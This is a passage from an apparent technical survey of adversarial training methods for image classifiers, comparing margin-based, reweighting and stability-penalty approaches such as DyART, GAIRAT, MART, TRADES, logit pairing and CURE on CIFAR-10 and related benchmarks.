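DyART leads TRADES by only 0.41 points at 8/255, with reported spreads of 0.14 and 0.19. Its lead in clean accuracy is much clearer, at 2.6 points, but TRADES is ahead at the two largest radii. With additional generated images, DyART reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it reached 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% robust accuracy, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for adversarial training.

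DyART also reduced the share of margins below 4/255 that shrank in a single update of the ordinarily trained network, from 29.2% to 15.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their cost function, which prioritises small margins, but that priority is weak with their CIFAR-10 settings. With $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$, the slope of the cost is 1 at a margin of zero and still 0.83 at the threshold, so the total cost falls even if a nearly zero margin shrinks by 0.8 units while one near the threshold grows by 1 unit. The threshold, the correct margin gradient and the search for the nearest error probably matter more than the exponential shape of the cost.

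The results of Brooks and colleagues are consistent with this. At the same weight of 25, the exponential cost did no better than the hinge it replaced, even under the weak attack. They attribute DyART's 33.24% under AutoAttack to its margin gradient. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the gradient, because DyART used a weight of 1,000 while the partial versions with FAB used the settings tuned for the first-order loss, including the weight of 25. The comparison also includes no ordinary adversarial training on VGG-16, so it cannot show whether DyART was worth using on that network.

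### When to use a margin method

If the classifier must withstand perturbations of one known radius, adversarial training or TRADES is the better starting point. DyART is worth trying when clean accuracy matters and there is time for a longer training search, since it matched TRADES at 8/255 and made fewer errors on clean images. The evidence doesn't support choosing MMA at a known radius, and first-order margin losses have failed when used as the only defence.

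The case for margin methods is stronger when the attack radius is uncertain, because their threshold doesn't have to match it. Even then, the choice of method should depend on AutoAttack results across the range of plausible radii. In the comparison above, DyART does best at radii up to 8/255, and TRADES does best from 12/255. If PGD training collapses at a large radius, the first thing to try is increasing the radius gradually during training, which needs no new loss or extra attack steps.

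Anyone who trains on margins should check the search as well as the network, by recording the share of correctly classified images that the search leaves out as already safe and running a targeted attack at radius $d_{\max}$ on a sample of them. If the attack succeeds on an image, training has wrongly stopped enlarging that image's margin. The choice of checkpoint also matters. When Brooks and colleagues selected a DyART network by clean accuracy instead of accuracy under attack, it had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack.

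## Set weights and radii example by example

MMA gives each image its own radius, but this requires searching for the nearest error. Methods that need less computation keep the loss of ordinary adversarial training and change each image's weight or the strength of the attack on it. These methods differ in which images they emphasize. GAIRAT and MAIL give larger weights to images on which the attack easily fools the classifier. Friendly adversarial training weakens the attack on those images, and helper-based training is meant to stop some margins from growing.

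### Weights from attack steps, margins and clean errors

A weighting method runs PGD on each image $x_i$ as usual and then minimises $\sum_i w_i\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$, where the weights $w_i$ add up to a fixed total in each batch. GAIRAT, a 2021 method whose name stands for geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, sets the weight from $\kappa_i$, the number of PGD steps that it takes to cause an error:

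$$w_i\ \propto\ \tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa_i/K)\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the total number of steps, and $\lambda$ shifts all the weights up or down. The value of $\kappa_i$ is 0 if the network is wrong before the attack starts, and $K$ if the attack never succeeds.

MAIL, also from 2021, uses the probability margin $m_i$ at the attacked image, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class:

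$$w_i\ \propto\ \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m_i-\beta)}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and $\beta$ is the margin at which the weight has fallen by half.

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, had already multiplied the loss by $e^{-\alpha m_i}$, with the same margin and a positive constant $\alpha$. They were defending against a different attacker, who also chooses which images to attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 53.38% under the usual uniform attack and 19.78% against this attacker. Their weights raised these figures to 54.10% and 23.62%. Unequal weights are part of the requirement when defending against this attacker. $R(\theta)$ counts every image equally, so when it is the requirement, the weights are only a means of training and have to improve an unweighted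 score.

MART (2020) leaves the main loss at full weight and adds a term that matters most for images the network gets wrong without an attack. With $p(x)$ for the network's class probabilities and $x'=x+\delta$ for the attacked image, its loss is

$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\Big(1-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first part is cross-entropy, and the second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. The KL divergence measures how far the attack changes the probabilities, and the factor $1-p_y(x)$ multiplies it. This factor is 0.02 when the network gives the correct class of a clean image probability 0.98, and 0.8 when it gives that class only 0.2.

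### How the weights shift the gradient in a small batch

Suppose 10-step PGD gives the following results for four images.

| Image | Steps to an error | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| C | None found | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | None found | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.90, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.10 for the four images. Multiplying each size by the image's weight gives that image's share of the total. The table uses $\lambda=-1$ for GAIRAT, and $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=0$ for MAIL.

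| Image | GAIRAT weight | MAIL weight | Share, equal weights | Share, GAIRAT | Share, MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.97 | 44% | 73% | 61% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.73 | 32% | 27% | 33% |
| C | 0.000006 | 0.18 | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| D | 0.000006 | 0.01 | 5% | 0% | 0.1% |

Unweighted cross-entropy already gives A and B three quarters of the gradient, and GAIRAT gives them all of it. GAIRAT also treats C and D alike, although the attack brought C much closer to being misclassified.

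Both measures of difficulty are poor substitutes for the input margin. With steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, PGD can reach the edge of the perturbation set in four steps, so a count of 5 to 10 steps reflects the length of the search more than the distance to the error. Rescaling the logits changes MAIL's weights without moving the decision boundary.

### GAIRAT and MAIL under AutoAttack

The original papers on GAIRAT and MAIL reported higher accuracy under PGD than ordinary adversarial training, but under AutoAttack both methods were less accurate than ordinary adversarial training. Xu and colleagues used the methods to train the same large network on CIFAR-10, with TRADES as the base loss for MAIL, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at several radii.

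| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| MART | 83.37% | 76.58% | 52.91% | 18.80% |

GAIRAT trails adversarial training by 15 points at 8/255. It also trails at 2/255, despite its higher clean accuracy, which suggests that it did not move effort from safe images to fragile ones, since that should have helped at small radii. Adding MAIL to TRADES lowers accuracy at 8/255 by about four points and raises clean accuracy by one point.

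*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists lower scores for GAIRAT (37.70%) and MAIL (39.60%) on a smaller network. Most of the listed figures come from other papers, and the MAIL figure is probably for a version without TRADES. In the same list, PGD training with averaged weights reached 49.89% and also had higher clean accuracy.

A likely reason for the inflated PGD scores is that the weights depend on whether the training attack succeeds. As Robey and colleagues' example showed, PGD can miss a misclassified point because a correctly classified one has higher cross-entropy. For example, it could end at a correctly classified point where the correct class has probability 0.28 and each of the nine others has 0.08.

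Ordinary adversarial training would keep lowering the loss there, which would probably help at the missed error as well. Because PGD found no error, GAIRAT reduces the weight to almost nothing, while MAIL, with the settings above, leaves a weight of 0.27. The image therefore stays fragile. A PGD test with the same loss counts it as robust, but an attack on each wrong class in turn can find the error. This would also explain why GAIRAT's accuracy fell further than MAIL's, though neither comparison tests the explanation directly.

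MART shows a milder version of the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' own runs on a large CIFAR-10 network, MART scored 57.47% under 100-step PGD and adversarial training scored 54.37%. Under AutoAttack they were nearly equal, at 50.89% and 50.96%. On Tiny-ImageNet, MART kept a lead of about one point under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was about two points lower. MART keeps every image in its main loss, which may be why it avoids GAIRAT's collapse.

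### Friendly adversarial training

Another approach is to keep equal weights and weaken the attack on images that are easy to fool. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that the strongest perturbations push images of one class deep into the region of another, making the two classes hard to separate. They plotted the hidden layers of a small network for two CIFAR-10 classes and found the classes heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but not when the attack stopped at the first error.

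Their method, friendly adversarial training, picks the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that cause an error by a set amount $\rho$:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_{j}L(\theta,x+\delta,j)\ \ge\ \rho$$

With cross-entropy, the difference in the constraint equals the highest score minus the score of the correct class, so the constraint requires a logit margin of $-\rho$ or lower. If no allowed perturbation satisfies it, training uses the perturbation with the highest loss, as usual.

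In practice, the method is PGD with an early stop:

1. Start at the clean image and check the prediction.
2. If the prediction is right, take another PGD step.
3. Once it is wrong, take up to $\tau$ further steps and stop.
4. Update the network on the final point with the ordinary loss.

If an image is 3/255 from the nearest error and PGD moves straight towards that error in steps of 2/255, the attack stops at 4/255 with $\tau=0$ and at 6/255 with $\tau=1$. Ordinary PGD continues to 8/255. If the network already misclassifies the clean image and $\tau=0$, it trains on the clean image alone. Zhang and colleagues treat $\tau$ times the step size as an approximation of $\rho$. The approximation is loose because $\tau$ times the step size is a distance in pixel values, while $\rho$ is a difference in scores, and the relation between them depends on the slope of the network.

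Cross-entropy still bounds the error when the attack stops early, because the bound holds at the mildest misclassified example as well as at the worst one. The bound still requires the attack to find a misclassified example whenever one exists.

Zhang and colleagues report better clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, with competitive robust accuracy and less computation because many attacks end early. They conclude that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy at all. Results elsewhere in this section give reasons to want AutoAttack figures for such a strong claim. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) argue in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* that a related early-stopping method may attack hard images too weakly and so limit the robustness that training can reach.

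### Whether adversarial training makes some margins too large

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training increases the margin along some directions by more than robustness requires, and that this excess lowers clean accuracy. Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), works as follows:

1. Find a perturbation $r$ of the image $x$ by attacking the current network.
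2. Create a helper example $x+2r$, which goes twice as far in the same direction.
3. Label it with the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts for $x+r$.
4. Add the cross-entropy on the helper example to a TRADES-like loss on $x$ and $x+r$.

When the helper label differs from the original label, the network should predict the original class at $x+r$ but stop predicting it by $x+2r$. With a radius of 8/255, this discourages a margin of 16/255 or more in that direction.

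This and the margin methods can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. An image can have a small input margin because a misclassified point is close by in one direction, but have more room than it needs in another. MMA and DyART are also partly consistent with the idea that a margin can be large enough, since both stop enlarging it at a threshold.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of DyART and TRADES gives some support to the claim that margin beyond the required radius reduces accuracy. TRADES was more robust at large radii but less accurate on clean images, though the two methods differ in many other ways. HAT's own scores look more like an ordinary trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack for HAT, against 56.56% and 25.02% for their own PGD training. The HAT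 figures come from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

A better test would be to train two networks with the same data, architecture and attack, use the helper loss in only one, and run AutoAttack on both at many radii. If the margin removed by the helper loss was excessive, the network trained with it should have higher clean accuracy, similar robust accuracy up to 8/255, and lower accuracy only at larger radii. Lower accuracy at 8/255 would mean that the helper loss removed margin the classifier needed. People should also label a sample of the helper examples. If they still see the original class at $x+2r$, the helper label is wrong, and the larger margin was correct even if it lowered clean accuracy.

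### Weaker attacks on the images nearest the boundary

Wang and colleagues tested whether images near the boundary need a full attack during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images that an attack could get the network to misclassify within 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbation of these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness, and reducing it to 0.8/255 also improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. They conclude that the weights and radii of near-boundary images matter little for robustness.

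The group may be too small to have much effect. In Xu and colleagues' results, the accuracy of adversarial training falls 6.6 points between radius 0 and 2/255, which suggests that only about 3% of test images lie within 0.8/255 of an error. The share is larger early in training, but weakening the attack on a few percent of images would have little effect even if those images mattered as much as the rest. Weakening it on a random group of the same size would show whether the group's size is the reason.

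*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) takes the opposite position for dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. It argues that the smallest margin governs robust risk and concentrates training on the images with the smallest margins. But raising the smallest margin improves robust accuracy at a given radius only if the margin grows past that radius.

Wang and colleagues built their finding into a method called RAAT, which uses a weak attack on near-boundary images and adds a consistency term. To compute the term, RAAT attacks two augmented copies of an image and blends the results. The term requires the prediction for this blend to match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies. On the large CIFAR-10 network, RAAT had 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for adversarial training. The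 gain was 3.3 points under 100-step PGD but 0.8 under AutoAttack, with a spread of about 0.25 across three runs. On a smaller network, a version built on ReBAT, a stronger recent method, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. These modest gains reflect the combined effect of the weak attack and the consistency term.

### Attacking only the low-margin images

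If safe images contribute little, training could skip the attack on them and save time. Ye and colleagues sample a quarter of each batch, with probabilities inversely proportional to the absolute logit margin of the clean image. They run 10-step PGD on the sample and add the clean loss on the whole batch. Because the margin is absolute, an image the network gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be sampled as one it gets safely right.

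They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and tested them with 40-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| PGD on a random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| PGD on a low-margin quarter | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| PGD on all images | 78.73% | 38.02% |

Selecting images by margin beat random selection by ten points and was slightly better than attacking every image. But the ordinarily trained network should score close to zero at this radius, so its 11.55% suggests that the test attack misses errors. Attacking a random quarter of the images also gave much lower clean accuracy than full PGD training, which is odd for a method that attacks fewer images. AutoAttack results and repeated runs would show whether the advantage is real. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, or 22% less, though Ye and colleagues describe this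 as nearly a twofold reduction.

### A weighting scheme written by an AI agent

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, test whether AI agents can invent machine-learning methods. One of their 140 tasks gives the agent code for PGD training, TRADES, MART and other baselines, and asks for a better way to train against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote a method whose attack maximises cross-entropy plus a smooth penalty on the logit margin. The training loss weights each image by

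$$w=0.35+0.65\,\max\big(1-p_y,\ \sigma(-m)\big)$$

where $p_y$ and the logit margin $m$ come from the clean image and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The weights apply to two losses on the attacked image. One is a margin penalty, and the other is a cross-entropy whose target lies between the true label and the network's own clean prediction. The ordinary clean loss keeps its full weight.

This design avoids GAIRAT's main weakness. The weight does not depend on the attack, so a failed attack cannot remove an image from training. The weight also never falls below 0.35, so the largest is less than three times the smallest. The attack still moves toward only the strongest wrong class at each step, so it can miss errors that a targeted attack would find.

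The expert reviewers called GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive of the five agents' methods and the only one that explicitly considered the logit margin. This does not show that the method was robust. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4 across all eight trustworthy-learning tasks, which also cover privacy and data poisoning, while the best human methods averaged 45.6. Qwen 3.6 Plus multiplied a TRADES-style loss by one minus the correct-class probability under attack. Its method did best of the five on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST.

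### Signs that a weighting scheme has failed

An unweighted network with the same architecture, attack and training time is the necessary baseline, and several warning signs are easy to check against it.

- The weighted network gains under PGD but not under an attack that targets each wrong class. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gap between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack was 3.4 points for adversarial training and 6.6 for MART.
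- A targeted attack fools many of the images with the lowest weights. Training has then stopped working on images that still need it.
- A few images dominate each batch. The quantity $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$ gives the effective number of images. In the batch of four above, it is 1.8 for GAIRAT and 2.4 for MAIL.
- Shuffling the weights among the images of a batch gives the same result, so the measure of difficulty adds nothing.
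- Accuracy under AutoAttack is lower at every radius, as with GAIRAT. A scheme that only moved effort between images should gain at some radii what it loses at others. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) offers a more detailed comparison across radii, based on margin slack, drift and survival margin: roughly, the margin available before an attack, the amount the attack removes and what remains.

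## Keep predictions stable across the neighbourhood

Weighting schemes change how much each training image counts, but still lower the loss at only one attacked point per image. Other objectives train the network so that its outputs or loss vary smoothly across the whole perturbation set. These objectives check smoothness at only a few points during training, so unlike the interval bounds in the next section, they do not guarantee it at the remaining points.

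### How TRADES splits the error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, the baseline in many of the comparisons above. A classifier can fail on an input in two ways. It can misclassify the clean input, or it can classify the clean input correctly and make an error elsewhere within the radius. These cases never overlap, so

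$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Here $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the worst-case error $R(\theta)$, and the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the error on clean inputs. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. For the ordinarily trained RobustBench network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the natural error is 5.22% and the boundary error is 94.78%.

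Training needs a smooth bound on both parts. Take two classes, with the sign of a score $f(x)$ as the prediction, and a decreasing loss $\phi$ with $\phi(0)\ge1$. If $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, some $x'$ in the ball has a score of the opposite sign or zero, so $f(x)f(x')\le0$. At that point $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 for any positive $\lambda$. The maximum of this quantity over the ball therefore bounds the boundary error, and Zhang and colleagues obtain

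$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb E\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

The starred quantities are the lowest values any classifier can reach, and $R_\phi$ is the expected loss on clean inputs. The function $\psi^{-1}$ gives the largest excess error that a given excess loss allows. The last term compares two outputs of the same network, so it doesn't contain the label.

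### The training step and its coefficient

For several classes, Zhang and colleagues replace both losses with cross-entropy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version with a KL divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. With $p(x)$ for the network's probabilities and $\beta=1/\lambda$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

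Training on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD could not start there.
2. Take 10 PGD steps of size 0.007 within a radius of 0.031 to increase the divergence from the clean output.
3. Add $\beta$ times the final divergence to the cross-entropy on the clean image, and update the network to reduce the total.

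Step 2 needs no label, so unlabelled images can contribute to the divergence term. But if the network misclassifies the clean image, the divergence term also penalises perturbations that would correct the mistake, and only the clean loss pushes the prediction towards the correct label. MART uses the same divergence and weights it most heavily on misclassified images.

The coefficient $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and tested each trained network with 20 steps of PGD.

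| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raises accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by about 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 2. Clean accuracy differs by more than 5 points between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, although Zhang and colleagues call the method "not very sensitive" to the coefficient. On MNIST at radius 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changes.

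"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the trade-off with inputs on a line whose class alternates in intervals of length $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. A classifier that follows the intervals has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while one that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures. The true class in this example changes within the radius, and the radius is usually chosen to prevent this. The example therefore doesn't show that photograph classifiers must give up accuracy to gain robustness at a radius of 8/255.

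### Where the calibration argument falls short

Zhang and colleagues call their loss "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising it on clean inputs gives the best possible predictions. This calibration does not ensure that minimising the TRADES loss minimises the worst-case error.

The training objective omits $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and relies on the coefficient to compensate. For the hinge loss, this omission changes nothing. For the logistic loss in base 2, which is two-class cross-entropy, an excess loss of 0.01 permits up to 12 percentage points of excess error.

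Switching to KL divergence also loses the bound on the boundary error. The cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed outputs is at least $\log 2$ whenever the prediction changes, so dividing it by $\log 2$ gives an upper bound on that error. KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the clean output, so it can be near zero even when the prediction changes. If a perturbation moves the correct class from probability 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The clean loss of 0.67 keeps the total loss from being small, but the stability term barely penalizes the flip.

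In the ball example of Frank and Niles-Weed, the bad classifier has scores near zero, and an attacker can make it wrong every time. Yet its loss under the KL version with $\beta=6$ is 0.6935, compared with a minimum of 0.6931. As with cross-entropy training, this problem matters only where the correct label is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how tight their bound is, on a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. The bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds. The two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small, but the robust error was itself only about 0.006. The test used the hinge loss, so it isn't evidence for or against leaving out $\psi^{-1}$ for cross-entropy.

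The method works better in practice than in theory. The published wide network with $\beta=6$ had 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and later 53.08% under AutoAttack, a moderate drop. But the penalty doesn't always keep predictions stable, even around training points. In a two-dimensional example from Hagai and Weiss, the TRADES boundary still crossed the balls around some of them.

### Adversarial logit pairing

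A similar-looking penalty fared much worse. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to adversarial training that pulls the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy together:

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i')\big)$$

$J$ is the adversarial training loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and $D$ is an $\ell_2$ loss. The attack that produces $x_i'$ uses the classification loss, whereas the attack in TRADES maximises the difference between the outputs.

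Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. The attacks took at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning the attacker tried to produce one particular wrong class.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the released model. Increasing the number of attack steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. Their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

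Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The test therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but the 27.9% remains unconfirmed. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower near the image. Attacks needed more steps on the paired network but eventually succeeded.

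Kannan and colleagues also proposed two versions of adversarial logit pairing that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) concluded that both only make the attacker's optimisation harder. They found that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

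Shrinking all the logits reduces the pairing penalty without moving the decision boundary, which is plausibly part of the problem. TRADES has the same weakness in principle, since smaller logits also bring the probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs closer together, but its attack at least searches for the largest remaining difference.

### Penalties on curvature

If a highly curved loss surface can keep an attack from finding errors, training can penalise the curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how the slope of the loss changes around an image. The eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, give the curvature in different directions. Training on attacked images greatly reduced these eigenvalues.

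They then asked how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the image, $c$ the increase in loss that causes an error, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation $r^*$ that causes an error satisfies

$$\lVert r^*\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

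With $\lVert g\rVert=1$ and $c=1$, the right-hand side is 1 for a flat surface, 0.5 for $\nu=4$ and 0.33 for $\nu=12$. The right-hand side equals the true distance if the gradient points along the direction of highest curvature. These two directions were nearly aligned after training on attacked images, with an average cosine of 0.90, up from 0.43 before.

Their method, CURE, penalises curvature without computing $H$. Multiplying $H$ by a direction $z$ is approximately the same as comparing the gradient at two nearby points, so the penalty is

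$$\frac1{h^2}\,\big\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the loss at $x$ and $h$ is the length of the step. Averaged over random Gaussian directions, this would estimate the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Only a few eigenvalues are large, so CURE chooses directions with high curvature, which saves gradient computations.

The results are better evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness than that CURE can replace adversarial training. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE scored 36.3%, and an adversarially trained one scored 43.7%. On a wider network the figures were 41.4% and 45.8%. These gaps of four to seven points are large, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the two methods comparable, and low curvature evidently doesn't explain all of the robustness.

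### Local linearity and few-step attacks

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest departure from a straight line anywhere in the perturbation set:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

This quantity bounds the effect of an attack, because the loss at $x+\delta$ can differ from the loss at $x$ by at most $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\epsilon,x)$. Their local linearity regulariser, LLR, therefore adds two terms to the clean loss:

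$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

Each training round uses a few gradient steps to find $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$, the perturbation where the straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong. It then reduces both the error of that prediction and the change in loss predicted from the gradient. The network needs a smooth activation function because the argument relies on the loss being differentiable.

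A small $\gamma$ also makes weak attacks reliable. If the loss is linear, the one-step attack FGSM finds the worst point in the $\ell_\infty$ set. If the loss differs from its linear approximation by at most $\gamma$, the loss at the FGSM point is at most $\gamma$ below the approximation's maximum, and the true maximum is at most $\gamma$ above it. The loss FGSM finds is therefore within $2\gamma$ of the true maximum.

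Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps, so FGSM could miss the maximum by up to 20, making its result meaningless. With four or more steps it was around 0.1, which limits the shortfall to about 0.2. These values come from a 50-step search, so the true $\gamma$ may be larger. Training has the same weakness, because a poor search for $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ makes the surface look straighter than it is.

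Qin and colleagues tested wide networks at 8/255 with attacks of increasing strength. The two strongest attacks use differences between logits, and the stronger of the two targets every wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | 20-step gradient attack | Untargeted | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
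| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weakest attack, but its accuracy drops 8 points under the strongest. The drop is 3 points for LLR and 2 for TRADES, so with either kind of stability penalty, accuracy under a weak attack better predicts accuracy under a strong one. LLR's lead over TRADES is less certain. LLR reached 52.81% on a deeper network, but the published TRADES network scored 52.5% under the strongest attack.

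The gain in speed is clearer on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues report that their method trains five times faster than adversarial training and reaches 47% accuracy at 4/255 under a strong untargeted attack. The accuracy figure comes from 1,000 test images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same departure from linearity at the attacked point, and combines this penalty with a scaled step size to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark of one-step training, the linearity penalties were slow (GradAlign) or unreliable (ELLE). NuAT, which penalises changes in the outputs as TRADES does, did better.

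### Adversarial distributional training

All the methods so far choose one perturbation per image in each round. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, train on a whole distribution of perturbations instead. For each image $x_i$, the attacker chooses a distribution $p$ over the perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big\}$$

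Without the entropy term $H(p)$, the attacker's best distribution would put all its weight on the worst perturbation, and the method would become ordinary adversarial training. Entropy is larger for a more spread-out distribution, so the attacker gains by covering several harmful regions.

In the explicit version of the method, each round works as follows.

1. Give every pixel value a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. Draw normal noise $r$ and set $\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$, which always stays within the radius.
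2. Average the gradient over $k$ such draws and adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to raise the loss plus the entropy term. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Draw perturbations from the final distribution and update the network to lower the loss on them.

This takes about $k$ times as long as PGD training. A faster version trains a second network to output $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the image. In a third version, that network also takes random numbers as input and outputs perturbations directly, so the distribution can take more complicated shapes.

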